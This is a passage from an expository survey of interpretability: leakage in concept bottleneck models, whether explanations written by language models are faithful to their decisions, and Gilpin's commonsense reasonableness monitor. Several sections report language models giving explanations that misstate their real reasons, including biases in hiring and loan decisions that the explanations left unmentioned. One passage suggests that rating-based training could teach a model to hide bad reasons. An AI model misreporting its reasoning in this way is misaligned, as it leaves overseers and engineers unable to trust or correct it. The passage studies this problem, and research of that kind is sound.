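In joint training, the number λ sets the weight given to predicting the concepts relative to predicting the answer. As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary network training, and as λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training.

Under independent training, f learns only from true values, so its training data may never have included a television with a stove score of 0.4. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to be less accurate, because the inputs f receives in use differ from those it was trained on.

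Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. In another test, they gave each bird species its own kind of background during training and then shuffled the backgrounds.

| Network | Error in arthritis grade (0–3 scale) | Wrong species | Wrong species, shuffled backgrounds |
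|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but reduced it by two to seven percentage points on the birds. It improved accuracy when the backgrounds changed, because several species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against several backgrounds in training. The concept networks still misidentified the species in about half of these images, and Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on which concepts are chosen and what changes between training and testing.

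They also tried to recover the same concepts after training, by fitting a linear model to the internal activity of an ordinary network. The linear model got 9 per cent of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck. Even an accurate linear model would not have allowed interventions, since nobody would know how to change the network's activity to alter one concept and nothing else.

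The main drawback of a bottleneck is the annotation it requires. The bird dataset has about 1.3 million concept values, 112 for each of 11,788 photographs. On the X-rays, needing fewer images partly made up for the extra labeling, since a sequential network trained on about a quarter of the images matched an ordinary one trained on all of them.

Interventions worked well on the X-rays, where correcting just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections with recorded values instead of having a radiologist make them. On the birds, however, corrections did not help the standard joint network, which was the most accurate of the three. On the X-rays, a joint network trained with a very small λ got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. This suggests that the scores carried information beyond the concepts they were named for.

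### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose the scene classifier must also recognise bathrooms, and half the photographs show bathrooms while the other half show small kitchens with no visible stove. Both scenes have the same true concept values (stove 0, sink 1, bed 0), so no rule based on those values can do better than guessing. But joint training might produce a first stage that scores sinks at 0.90 in kitchens and 0.98 in bathrooms. Both scores are close to the true value of 1, so the concept error hardly rises, and the second stage can classify every photograph correctly with a threshold of 0.94.

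This is called leakage, which means that the concept scores carry information their names don't describe. The explanation "there is a sink, so this is a bathroom" is readable but not faithful, because the difference between 0.90 and 0.98 decided the answer. Whatever produced that difference, perhaps tiles or a towel, has no name in the concept layer. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a network tells cats from dogs by whether "fur" or "tail" gets the slightly higher score.

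Leakage also makes interventions backfire. If a user confirms that a kitchen has a sink by setting the sink score to 1, the network will change its correct answer from "kitchen" to "bathroom".

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where ĉ stands for the exact scores, c for the same scores rounded to 0 or 1, and H for the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. In the example, the rounded scores leave one bit of uncertainty, kitchen or bathroom, and the exact scores leave none, so the leakage is one bit.

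In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found strong evidence of leakage by training X-ray networks with one concept instead of ten. A single clinical sign does not determine the grade of arthritis, and predicting the grade from a sign's true value gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the sign. The jointly trained networks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, not far from the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. They had evidently learned to encode much of the information about the grade in the one concept score.

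The results for the independent and sequential networks were close to the true-value figures. Margeloiu and colleagues reasoned that training did not reward these networks' first stages for encoding the answer, because those stages were trained without it. The 2025 paper on uncertainty also recommends sequential training to reduce leakage.

However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential networks can leak even when their training doesn't reward it. They trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. Both true values were therefore always 0, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. A score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours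 and everything else, so it carries some information about where the image lies among all the others, which the second stage can learn to use.

A network can predict accurately even from meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and used the side of each boundary an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, a network distinguished odd from even digits with 92 per cent accuracy when given the exact concept scores, and 78 per cent when given the true 0s and 1s for each image's side. A concept network's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task.

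Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another test, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the network had concepts for only two of them. When those two agree, the label is certain, and when they disagree, both labels are equally likely, so predictions from those two concepts alone can be at most 75 per cent accurate. The joint networks exceeded 90 per cent under most settings of λ. Mahinpei and colleagues then added a spare unit, hoping that it would learn the missing concept and keep that information out of the named ones. It did not do so consistently, and in some runs it also picked up information about the named concepts.

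### Does the "leg" score depend on the leg?

Apart from leakage, which concerns what the second stage extracts from a score, the first stage may not be detecting the right thing. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports the same failure for every training method tested on the bird photographs.

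Heat maps are fallible, as the sanity checks showed, and Margeloiu and colleagues concede that theirs may not suit concept networks. The finding is still believable because of how Koh and colleagues prepared the bird labels. The original labels were noisy, so they replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even when its wings are out of sight. A network can do well on such labels by recognising the crow and listing the features crows usually have. It would then be inferring the wing colour from the species, so an explanation that it identified the species by its wing colour would have the order backwards.

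*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) cautions that the fault may lie in the data rather than the architecture, and argues for labelling a concept as present only when it is visible in the image. That would remove the shortcut, but it would also rule out the annotation method that takes the least work, which is to describe each class once.

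### Stopping the leak

An obvious remedy is to round the scores, so that the second stage receives only 0s and 1s. In the bathroom example, 0.90 and 0.98 both become 1 and the network has to guess, which is the honest result. Havasi and colleagues call this a hard concept network, as opposed to a soft one that passes on the exact scores. They compared the two on the bird photographs, counting the concepts as correct only if the network got all 112 right at once:

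| Network | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in turn | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use concepts as explanations. The network identifies the species correctly four times out of five but almost never gets all 112 concepts right. That is a harsh standard, since one wrong feather colour is enough to fail it, but the same network also got worse when Havasi and colleagues corrected its concepts.

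The last row is their proposal. An ordinary first stage scores each concept separately, so it cannot represent that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. Their first stage predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. This nearly closed the gap in species accuracy without leakage, and corrections helped more than in any other version. But by their timings, it took five to seven times as long to train as a soft network.

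When important concepts are missing, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no concepts whose meanings the network learns during training. The network can also predict without the side channel, so a user who needs a full explanation can give up some accuracy to get one.

Other repairs have had mixed results. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) rounds the scores from many slightly different versions of the first stage and averages the resulting predictions. Accuracy then fell to about 50 per cent, as it should, on test problems whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a method for making concept scores uncorrelated does not prevent leakage, because two uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. Rounding doesn't fully prevent leakage either, since 100 random concepts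 gave 78 per cent accuracy even when their scores were rounded to 0s and 1s.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to treat leakage as a defect, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a network that cannot leak will then be too inaccurate to use. Until recently, almost everyone working on these networks treated leakage as a defect.

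He distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Task leakage occurs when a score carries more information about the answer than the true concept does, as the sink score did. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a score carries extra information about another concept, for example if the sink score revealed whether there was a stove. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure both, but they can only estimate them when the scores are continuous and have many dimensions. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) takes an information-theoretic approach and classes leakage as a form of shortcut learning.

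He considers leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and keeps that information separate from the part of the score that an intervention changes. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures how wrong the answer still is after every named concept is set to its true value.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independently trained network with almost no leakage identified the species correctly 47.6 per cent of the time. A network with the same 22 concepts, 500 unnamed units and the new training term did so 73.3 per cent of the time. It predicted the concepts about as well as the first network, and it still improved when he corrected those predictions. He also compared the five largest weights each network used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two leak-free networks trained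 from different random starting points.

So leakage need not ruin interventions, and accuracy that depends on it can be worth having. The evidence that a leaky network's decisions can still be explained through its named concepts is weaker. The five largest weights may belong to named concepts while hundreds of small weights together decide the prediction, and the 26 extra percentage points of accuracy had to come from information outside the 22 named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when the concept list is incomplete, a leak-free network's explanation is also partial at best.

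That is a fair answer for a user who wants to correct a wrong prediction about a wing, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for a spurious correlation, who is worried about the information that has no name. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn but sets the problem aside because it affects neural networks in general.

### Letting a language model propose the concepts

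Newer networks avoid most of the annotation by generating concepts automatically. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) ask the language model GPT-4 for the features that matter most in recognising each class and for the things most commonly seen around it. They discard suggestions that are too long, too similar to a class name or rarely detectable in the images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then replaces the human annotators. They train each unit to respond most strongly to the images that CLIP matches with its concept, and they keep few nonzero weights in the final stage so that a person can read it.

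Xie and colleagues add a second level, so that one set of concepts supports "dog" and a more specific set supports "border collie". They report better accuracy than earlier networks with sparse final stages, but this doesn't show that their network matches an ordinary one. Espinosa Zarlenga reads three earlier label-free methods as showing that such networks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, so their concepts must be missing something. The approach also needs concepts that people can put into words and a model like CLIP that has learned them, and a specialised medical task may have neither.

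Since no person has labelled the images, somebody has to check that the units match their names. *Show and Tell* (2025) did this for SALF-CBM, a label-free network that also records where in the image each concept appears. In the study, 25 people looked at the five images that activated a unit most strongly and judged whether the unit's name described something the images had in common. SALF-CBM's units were rated significantly better than units from an ordinary network that were named afterwards. This is good evidence that the names fit the images with the highest concept scores, but leakage happens in the small differences between scores, which the top five images cannot reveal.

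Asking a language model what is commonly seen around a class can also help expose spurious correlations. For cows, the model could well suggest grass. If the network relied on grass to recognize cows, the "grass" concept would have a large weight, which an engineer could see by reading the final stage.

### Named steps and named relations

A list of concepts can describe what is in a picture, but many questions need several steps of reasoning. Neural module networks use a separate small network for each step. To answer whether there are more pans than plates, for instance, one module might find the pans, another the plates, two more count them and a last one compare the counts. The resulting layout reads like an explanation. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021), in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, describe modular systems as interpretable by design, though mostly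 tested on synthetic data.

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian and colleagues tested this assumption on two more natural datasets, one about pairs of photographs and one about passages of text. They compared each module's output with what its name implied. The outputs often didn't match the names, so the layout did not faithfully describe how the network reached its answer. The cause resembles that of leakage. If training rewards only the final answer, a module called "find" can pass on anything that helps later modules.

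Subramanian and colleagues then trained the modules on their intermediate outputs as well as the answer, and chose designs that encouraged each module to perform its intended function. The modules became much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy. As with concept networks, this training required someone to supply extra labels.

A scene graph is another intermediate representation, which records the objects in a picture and the relations between them as triples such as (pan, on, stove). Relations matter for common sense because many absurdities involve ordinary objects in the wrong relation. A photograph of a man walking a dog contains the same concepts (man, dog and leash) as one of a dog walking a man, and only the relation differs. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, note that most concept methods capture little of this structure.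 They also note that known relations constrain what a network can sensibly predict. If it detects a head, for example, there should be a person too. A program could check such rules automatically, but each triple is itself a prediction, so the relation "on" can be as unfaithful as the concept "sink".

### When a named layer explains the decision

For a concept layer to explain an answer, the named concepts have to be enough to produce it. Havasi and colleagues measure this with a completeness score,

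C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

which is the information that the concepts carry about the answer, divided by the information that the concepts and the input carry together. For the small kitchens and bathrooms, C is 0, because the true concepts don't help at all. A score near 1 means that the network has little need of a side channel, although a soft network may still leak, as theirs did on the birds.

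The second stage also has to use each score only as a measure of the concept it is named after. An engineer can check this by rounding the scores, retraining the second stage on them and measuring how far accuracy falls. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using a large fall for debugging, because it shows that the concept list is wrong or too coarse. In the bathroom case, accuracy would fall from 100 to 50 per cent, and the engineer might respond by adding "bath" and "fridge" to the list. A small fall is less informative when the list is long, because even 100 random concepts can support accurate predictions.

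Each score also has to depend on the object it names. Editing the picture tests this directly. If someone paints out the stove, the stove score should drop and the bed score should not change. A network is more likely to pass this test if its labels describe what is visible in each photograph, as the X-ray labels did.

Finally, a person has to be able to follow the second stage. Three concepts and two formulas are easy to follow, but a second stage that predicts 200 species from 112 concepts has to be sparse and linear, or equally simple. However, on the X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that interventions worked less well with a linear second stage than with a small neural network, and they could not explain why.

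Even a network that meets all these conditions explains only how it uses the concepts. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis without causing it. Setting the swelling score to 0 shows what the network would have predicted, but not what would happen to the patient's knee if the swelling went down. The concept layer also does not explain its own scores. It can reveal that the network mistook a television for a stove, but to find out why, the engineer has to examine the first stage, which is still a black box.

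## Do commonsense explanations written by a language model show how it decided?

A concept layer can only report the concepts on its list, whereas a language model, a network trained to continue text, can write a sentence about anything. The step between question and answer can therefore be a piece of commonsense knowledge, such as "people carry food in backpacks on hikes". This avoids the problem of missing concepts but makes it harder to establish whether the answer depended on the sentence's content.

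### A sentence between the question and the answer

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) tried this on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion".

The researchers first paid crowd workers to explain the correct answers. Each worker saw a question with its answer, highlighted the relevant words and wrote a short reason, such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The resulting dataset, Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), has one explanation for each of 7,610 training questions and 950 development questions. The researchers rejected very short or formulaic explanations, but many of the rest were noisy.

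They then used CoS-E in a procedure called Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations, or CAGE:

1. They trained GPT, an early language model, to write an explanation from the question and the options, without the correct answer.
2. GPT wrote an explanation for each new question.
3. BERT, a second language model, received the question and the explanation together with each option in turn, and the option with the highest score became the answer.

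CAGE answered 64.7 per cent of the test questions correctly, ten percentage points more than the best earlier system, while people scored 95.3 per cent. The earlier system was GPT answering directly, so some of the gain may have come from using BERT. The development questions allow a fairer comparison. BERT scored 63.8 per cent on them without the generated explanations and 72.6 per cent with them. But the gain disappeared on a later, harder version of CommonsenseQA with five options per question, where BERT scored 56.7 per cent alone and 55.7 per cent with CAGE.

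These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested four more recent language models on ECQA, a dataset built from CommonsenseQA. The models averaged 76 per cent without worked examples.

### Why a useful explanation may be unfaithful

CAGE's answers did depend on its explanations. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60 to 30 per cent. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls such dependence causal faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation to describe how the model reached its decision. Someone debugging the model needs explanatory faithfulness, which a causally faithful explanation can lack.

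An explanation may help just by containing a word from the right option. BERT's accuracy rose to 89.8 per cent when it received the human explanations for the development questions, but the people who wrote those explanations had seen the answers. With only the explanations that shared no words with any option, accuracy was 67.6 per cent. These made up 23 per cent of the total, so BERT also had fewer explanations to learn from, but the difference suggests that much of the benefit came from words shared with an option.

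CAGE's explanations, which GPT wrote, could also contradict its answers, which a separate network, BERT, chose. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer was the only place to store linens. The correct option was "dresser drawers", but BERT chose another.

In another experiment, GPT wrote its explanations after it had received the answer. These were often identical to the ones it had written beforehand, or differed only in word order. People who saw an explanation without the question guessed the model's answer 42 per cent of the time with either kind. A reader therefore has little chance of telling from the wording whether an explanation could have influenced the answer.

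Dhaini and colleagues provide stronger evidence that usefulness and faithfulness are separate. They put six solved examples into each prompt, with or without explanations, and measured how well the models answered new questions. On ECQA, the four models averaged:

| Explanations in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1% |
| Written by the model itself | 75.3% |
| Written by people | 77.3% |
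| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9% |

GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models, also supplied explanations for the other three. Because these came from a different network, they could not describe how the three models made decisions, but they still helped more, on average, than the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations did not describe real decisions either, because Dhaini and colleagues chose examples that the model had originally got wrong and asked it to explain the correct answer. Explanations of the answers the model had actually given were less useful on average.

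Dhaini and colleagues also tried selecting the models' own explanations by faithfulness, using two automatic measures. The first rewrites an explanation to support a different answer, gives it back to the model and checks whether the model switches to that answer. The second averages three checks. Choosing the least faithful explanations raised accuracy on ECQA by 4.6 percentage points under the first measure and lowered it by 15.5 points under the second, mostly because one model did very badly. The measures disagreed about roughly half the explanations. Some of this disagreement may come from the cut-off, since only the top quarter counted as faithful under the second measure. Even so, a single faithfulness score is a poor basis for trusting an explanation.

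### Checking the steps behind an answer

A model can also lay out its reasons as small steps that someone can mark right or wrong. *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduced TRIP, a benchmark for such steps. It contains pairs of short stories about household events that differ in one sentence. In one pair, Ann unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. In story A she then writes in the book, but in story B she hears the telephone ring. Each sentence is plausible by itself, so a system has to consider the whole story to see that B is unreasonable.

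A system earns credit at three levels, and each level also requires everything above it. These are the test scores for a system based on the language model RoBERTa:

| Measure | What the system must identify | In the telephone story | RoBERTa | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The plausible story | Story A | 72.9% | 49.5% |
| Consistency | The two conflicting sentences | She unplugs the telephone; it rings | 19.1% | 10.7% |
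| Verifiability | The conflicting physical states | Unplugging cuts the power; ringing needs power | 9.1% | 0.0% |

The system identified the right pair of conflicting sentences for only about a quarter of its correct choices, and for about an eighth it also predicted the right physical states. In 31 per cent of the validation stories, it correctly predicted the physical states in the conflicting sentences but did not flag the conflict.

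Training on the final answer made this worse. When Storks and colleagues trained RoBERTa on every level, including the choice of story, its accuracy on the validation stories was 75.2 per cent but its verifiability was 0.9 per cent. When they left out the training signal for the choice of story, accuracy fell slightly to 73.6 per cent and verifiability rose to 10.6 per cent. They suggest that training on the final choice pushes the system to rely on statistical cues in the wording. When they trained RoBERTa on the choice alone, it reached up to 97 per cent accuracy but gave no intermediate steps to check.

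The fall from 72.9 to 9.1 per cent shows that most of the correct choices were not based on a correct physical account, but it doesn't show what they were based on instead. Even a fully correct chain doesn't prove that the system used it, because the part that detects conflicts receives an encoding of each sentence as well as the predicted physical states, and can work from the encodings alone. When Storks and colleagues stopped training the system to predict states, accuracy stayed between 71 and 75 per cent while verifiability fell to zero, so the system evidently didn't need correct states to maintain its accuracy. This resembles a concept network with a side channel, which can reach the right answer using information that its named concepts don't describe.

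Later systems improved unevenly. *From Heuristic to Analytic* (2023) reports that two systems from 2022 achieved near-perfect accuracy on TRIP, but the best consistency was 77.3 per cent and the best verifiability 32.4 per cent. The systems were much better at finding the conflicting sentences than at identifying the physical reason for the conflict. Current language models may do better on all three measures, but a high accuracy score alone would not show that.

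### Changing a word to test the explanation

TRIP tests whether a model's steps are true by comparing them with the correct ones. Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the edit. Siegel and colleagues did this by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into commonsense questions and similar language tasks.

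In one example, researchers gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and asked whether it implied that the man was outdoors. The model first gave a probability of 99.8 per cent to "neutral", meaning that the description did not settle the question. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave 93.8 per cent to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. That is a sensible reason, and "entailment" is the correct answer in the dataset, but the man was also sweeping the ground in the original description, and the explanation did not mention "greyish", the added word that had changed the model's answer.

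For each such case, let I be 1 if the inserted word changes the answer and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if the explanation contains that word and 0 otherwise. The simplest score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, that is, the average of E when I = 1. However, a model could get a perfect score by copying the whole question every time. Siegel and colleagues therefore also measure the correlation between E and I, which is positive when explanations mention influential words more often than the other inserted words.

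This correlation depends heavily on how long the explanations are. Suppose that researchers insert 1,000 words and only 20 of them change the answer:

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned (of 20) | Harmless words mentioned (of 980) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 49 | 0.21 |
| Long | 16 | 392 | 0.11 |

The long explanations mention twice as many of the influential words but get about half the correlation, because harmless words are so common that mentioning them lowers the correlation substantially. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance between harmless and influential words is realistic. On one of the three datasets, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed Qwen's answer, and Qwen's short explanations scored better than its long ones.

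Siegel and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for the trade-off. They request explanations of several lengths, plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of harmless words mentioned, and measure the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence, and 1 if they separate the two kinds of word perfectly. The two rows above would together give 0.76.

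They tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models had more faithful explanations by this measure, and every measure rose with accuracy on the tasks. Models trained to follow instructions could lengthen or shorten their explanations on request, but this did not clearly make them better at telling influential words from those with little influence.

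This is encouraging, but the test covers a narrow kind of influence. It cannot detect a bias that was already affecting the answer before the insertion, and it counts any mention of the inserted word, even if the explanation misdescribes the word's effect. Siegel and colleagues also point out that they used natural commonsense tasks, in which people would probably accept an accurate model's real reasons. Faithfulness might be much worse when people would reject the real reason. The researchers cite a study of hiring, loan and university admission decisions in which eight language models had biases, including some related to gender, race and religion, that their explanations did not mention.

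### When a stated rule and the predictions come apart

Most written explanations are too vague to compare with a model's predictions on other inputs. For example, "A hamburger with friends indicates a good time" has no clear implications for a question about knitting. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) avoided this by asking for rules that a computer could run.

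Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, 20 tasks that involved classifying points on a plane. The classes formed patterns such as spirals, rings and checkerboards. In each task the model received 160 labelled points, predicted the labels of 40 more, and wrote its rule in words and as a formula. Garnelo and Czarnecki drew the boundary that the formula implied and judged by eye whether the predictions and the rule matched the true pattern.

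| Predictions match the data? | Stated rule matches the data? | Tasks | Could the rule be faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 | Yes, though another method could give the same predictions |
| Yes | No | 4 | Unlikely, because the rule implies a different boundary |
| No | No | 10 | Yes, if the model followed the wrong rule it stated |

Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that predictions, explanations and the truth are substantially decoupled. The clearest evidence is the four tasks in which the model predicted well but stated a wrong rule. The ten tasks in which both the predictions and the stated rule were wrong are harder to interpret, because the researchers compared each rule with the data and not directly with the model's predictions. These tasks could include cases in which the model used a wrong rule and reported it accurately.

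Another of their experiments suggests why the formula a model writes might not match how it predicts. On similar tasks with 60 labelled points, the model's predictions agreed about 91 per cent of the time with a method that copies the label of the nearest known point. A model that predicts in roughly this way could do well on a spiral without having a formula for it, and the formula it wrote on request would then be a separate guess about the pattern.

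These proportions probably do not carry over to commonsense questions. The study made one request per task to a single model, and its tasks used coloured points on a plane, whereas people have written down many ordinary reasons involving things like hamburgers and telephones. A model's stated reason may well match its real one more often on commonsense questions, as Siegel and colleagues suggest for accurate models. But a model can still predict correctly and give a wrong account of how it did so. This is harder to notice on commonsense questions, because few explanations can be turned into a formula and run.

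### What a sensible or absurd explanation is worth

A sensible explanation can justify an answer, but it is weak evidence of how the model decided, since the explanation about the man sweeping was also sensible. Testing the cause requires changing both what the explanation cites and what it leaves out. If a model rejects the telephone story because Ann unplugged the telephone, changing "unplugged" to "dusted" should make the model accept the story, and swapping her pencil for a pen should make no difference.

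An absurd explanation shows that something has gone wrong, but the answer may still be correct. For a question about how knitting makes people feel, GPT wrote that "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing". That is false, but it points to the correct option, "relaxation". To find out whether such an explanation harmed the answer, an engineer can check whether the answer is correct and whether the model wrote the explanation before or after it. If the explanation came first, the engineer can correct it and have the model answer again. If the answer changes, the explanation had influenced it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused that answer.

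An explanation may also seem absurd because it is faithful, as when a classifier relies on the grass behind a cow and a heat map highlights that grass. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their responses, which favours explanations that sound plausible. This does little harm when the model's real reasons are good, but when they are bad, it could teach the model to leave out the reasons an engineer needs to see.

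## How does a commonsense monitor recognise an unreasonable prediction?

A language model's stated reasons may not be accurate, but an engineer can reject an absurd answer without knowing how the network produced it. A reasonableness monitor automates this by checking the output, such as the caption "a mailbox crosses the street", against commonsense facts and rules.

Leilani Gilpin, whose thesis is the source of the walking mailbox example, developed several versions of the monitor at MIT between 2018 and 2020. *Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) set out her original, broader idea that each part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with. If it could not, that would be evidence that a part had failed, that someone had subverted it, or that communication between the parts had broken down. The monitor for captions likewise treats a description as unreasonable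 unless it can find grounds for accepting it.

### Following the mailbox through the program

*Monitoring Scene Understanders with Conceptual Primitive Decomposition and Commonsense Knowledge* (Gilpin, Macbeth and Florentine, 2018) presented the first complete version of the monitor, and Gilpin describes how it works in her thesis. The monitor accepts any description with at least a subject and a verb.

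The program first tags each word with its part of speech, then uses a few patterns to group the words into phrases. For example, an article followed by any number of adjectives and a noun makes a noun phrase. In the mailbox caption, it finds the noun phrases "a mailbox" and "the street" and the verb "crosses".

Nobody could write a separate rule for every English verb, so the program next replaces the verb with a more general action. These actions come from Roger Schank, who argued in the 1970s that a small set of conceptual primitives can represent what people do, whatever language they describe it in. The monitor uses only his physical ones:

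- MOVE covers moving oneself, a part of one's body or another thing.
- PROPEL means applying a force to something or striking it.
- INGEST means taking something inside, as in eating.
- EXPEL means the reverse.
- GRASP means taking hold of something or becoming attached to it.

Schank had a separate primitive, PTRANS, for changing location. Gilpin merged it with MOVE because she had trouble finding words in ConceptNet that distinguished the two.

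The program chooses a primitive using anchor points, which are ConceptNet entries that stand for the primitives. MOVE has the anchor points "move", "action" and "go". INGEST has "eat" and "drink" as well as "ingest", because few people say "ingest" and ConceptNet has few links for it. The program reduces "crosses" to "cross" and looks for chains of IsA links from "cross" to the anchor points. It then picks MOVE, the primitive whose anchor point is the fewest links away.

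A second set of anchor points sorts the things in the sentence into broad categories, again by following IsA links. A mailbox is an object and a street is a place. If the search finds no link at all, the code assigns a default category, apparently "object". Each category has a list of permitted roles:

| Category | May perform | May undergo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | All five actions | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
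| Animal | All five actions | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Vehicle | All five actions | MOVE, PROPEL |
| Object | GRASP | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Plant | None | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Weather | PROPEL | None |
| Place | None | None |

Gilpin allows vehicles to move, assuming that someone is driving them. The mailbox is in the "object" row, which does not list MOVE among the actions an object can perform, so the caption fails. Other captions fail because the thing acted on cannot undergo the action. In "a man pushes the wind", the man can PROPEL things, but no one can PROPEL weather.

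In the slides for her thesis defence, Gilpin writes the test for MOVE as a logical rule:

(x, hasProperty, animate) ∧ (x, locatedNear, y) ⇒ ((x, MOVE, y), isA, REASONABLE)

Under this rule, it is reasonable for x to move across y if x is animate and people normally find x near y. A mailbox crossing a street meets the second condition, since mailboxes stand near streets, but it is not animate. The rule gives sufficient conditions for a movement to be reasonable but none for it to be unreasonable. The monitor rejects whatever it cannot show to be reasonable, so a gap in ConceptNet can cause a false alarm. For example, the monitor would classify an animal missing from ConceptNet as an "object" and reject any caption in which it walked.

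Finally, the program prints its reasons: a mailbox is an object that cannot move on its own, so it is unreasonable for one to cross the street. Unlike the explanations that language models write, these reasons come from the steps that produced the verdict, so they faithfully explain the monitor's decision, though not the network's.

An earlier version of the monitor did not use primitives. It compared the facts in ConceptNet about the things in a caption and checked whether they were close enough. This worked for the mailbox, but *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, a set of slides by Gilpin, shows that it rejected "a penguin eats food" because penguins live in Antarctica and food is found in the refrigerator, so the two could not be in the same place. Once a program has classified eating as INGEST, it can check only whether a penguin can eat and whether food is something an animal can eat,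 and ignore where each is found.

### What the hurricane changes

Now suppose the caption is "a mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane". The parser finds the prepositional phrase "in a hurricane" and stores it as context. The program recognises the hurricane without ConceptNet because Gilpin entered four extreme conditions by hand: hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods.

An outside force can now explain the movement, so the program replaces MOVE with PROPEL. Weather can PROPEL things and an object can be PROPELled, so the program accepts the caption. The printed explanation says that a mailbox cannot move on its own, but that a hurricane can move a stationary object.

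This reasoning is sensible and would be hard to get from a list of forbidden captions, but the categories are too coarse to represent how strong the wind is or how heavy the object is. The same rules would therefore accept that an anvil could cross the street in a hurricane. The method also depends on the caption mentioning the weather, and a network describing a flying mailbox might not mention it. Gilpin's slides suggest that a car's weather sensor could supply the missing fact.

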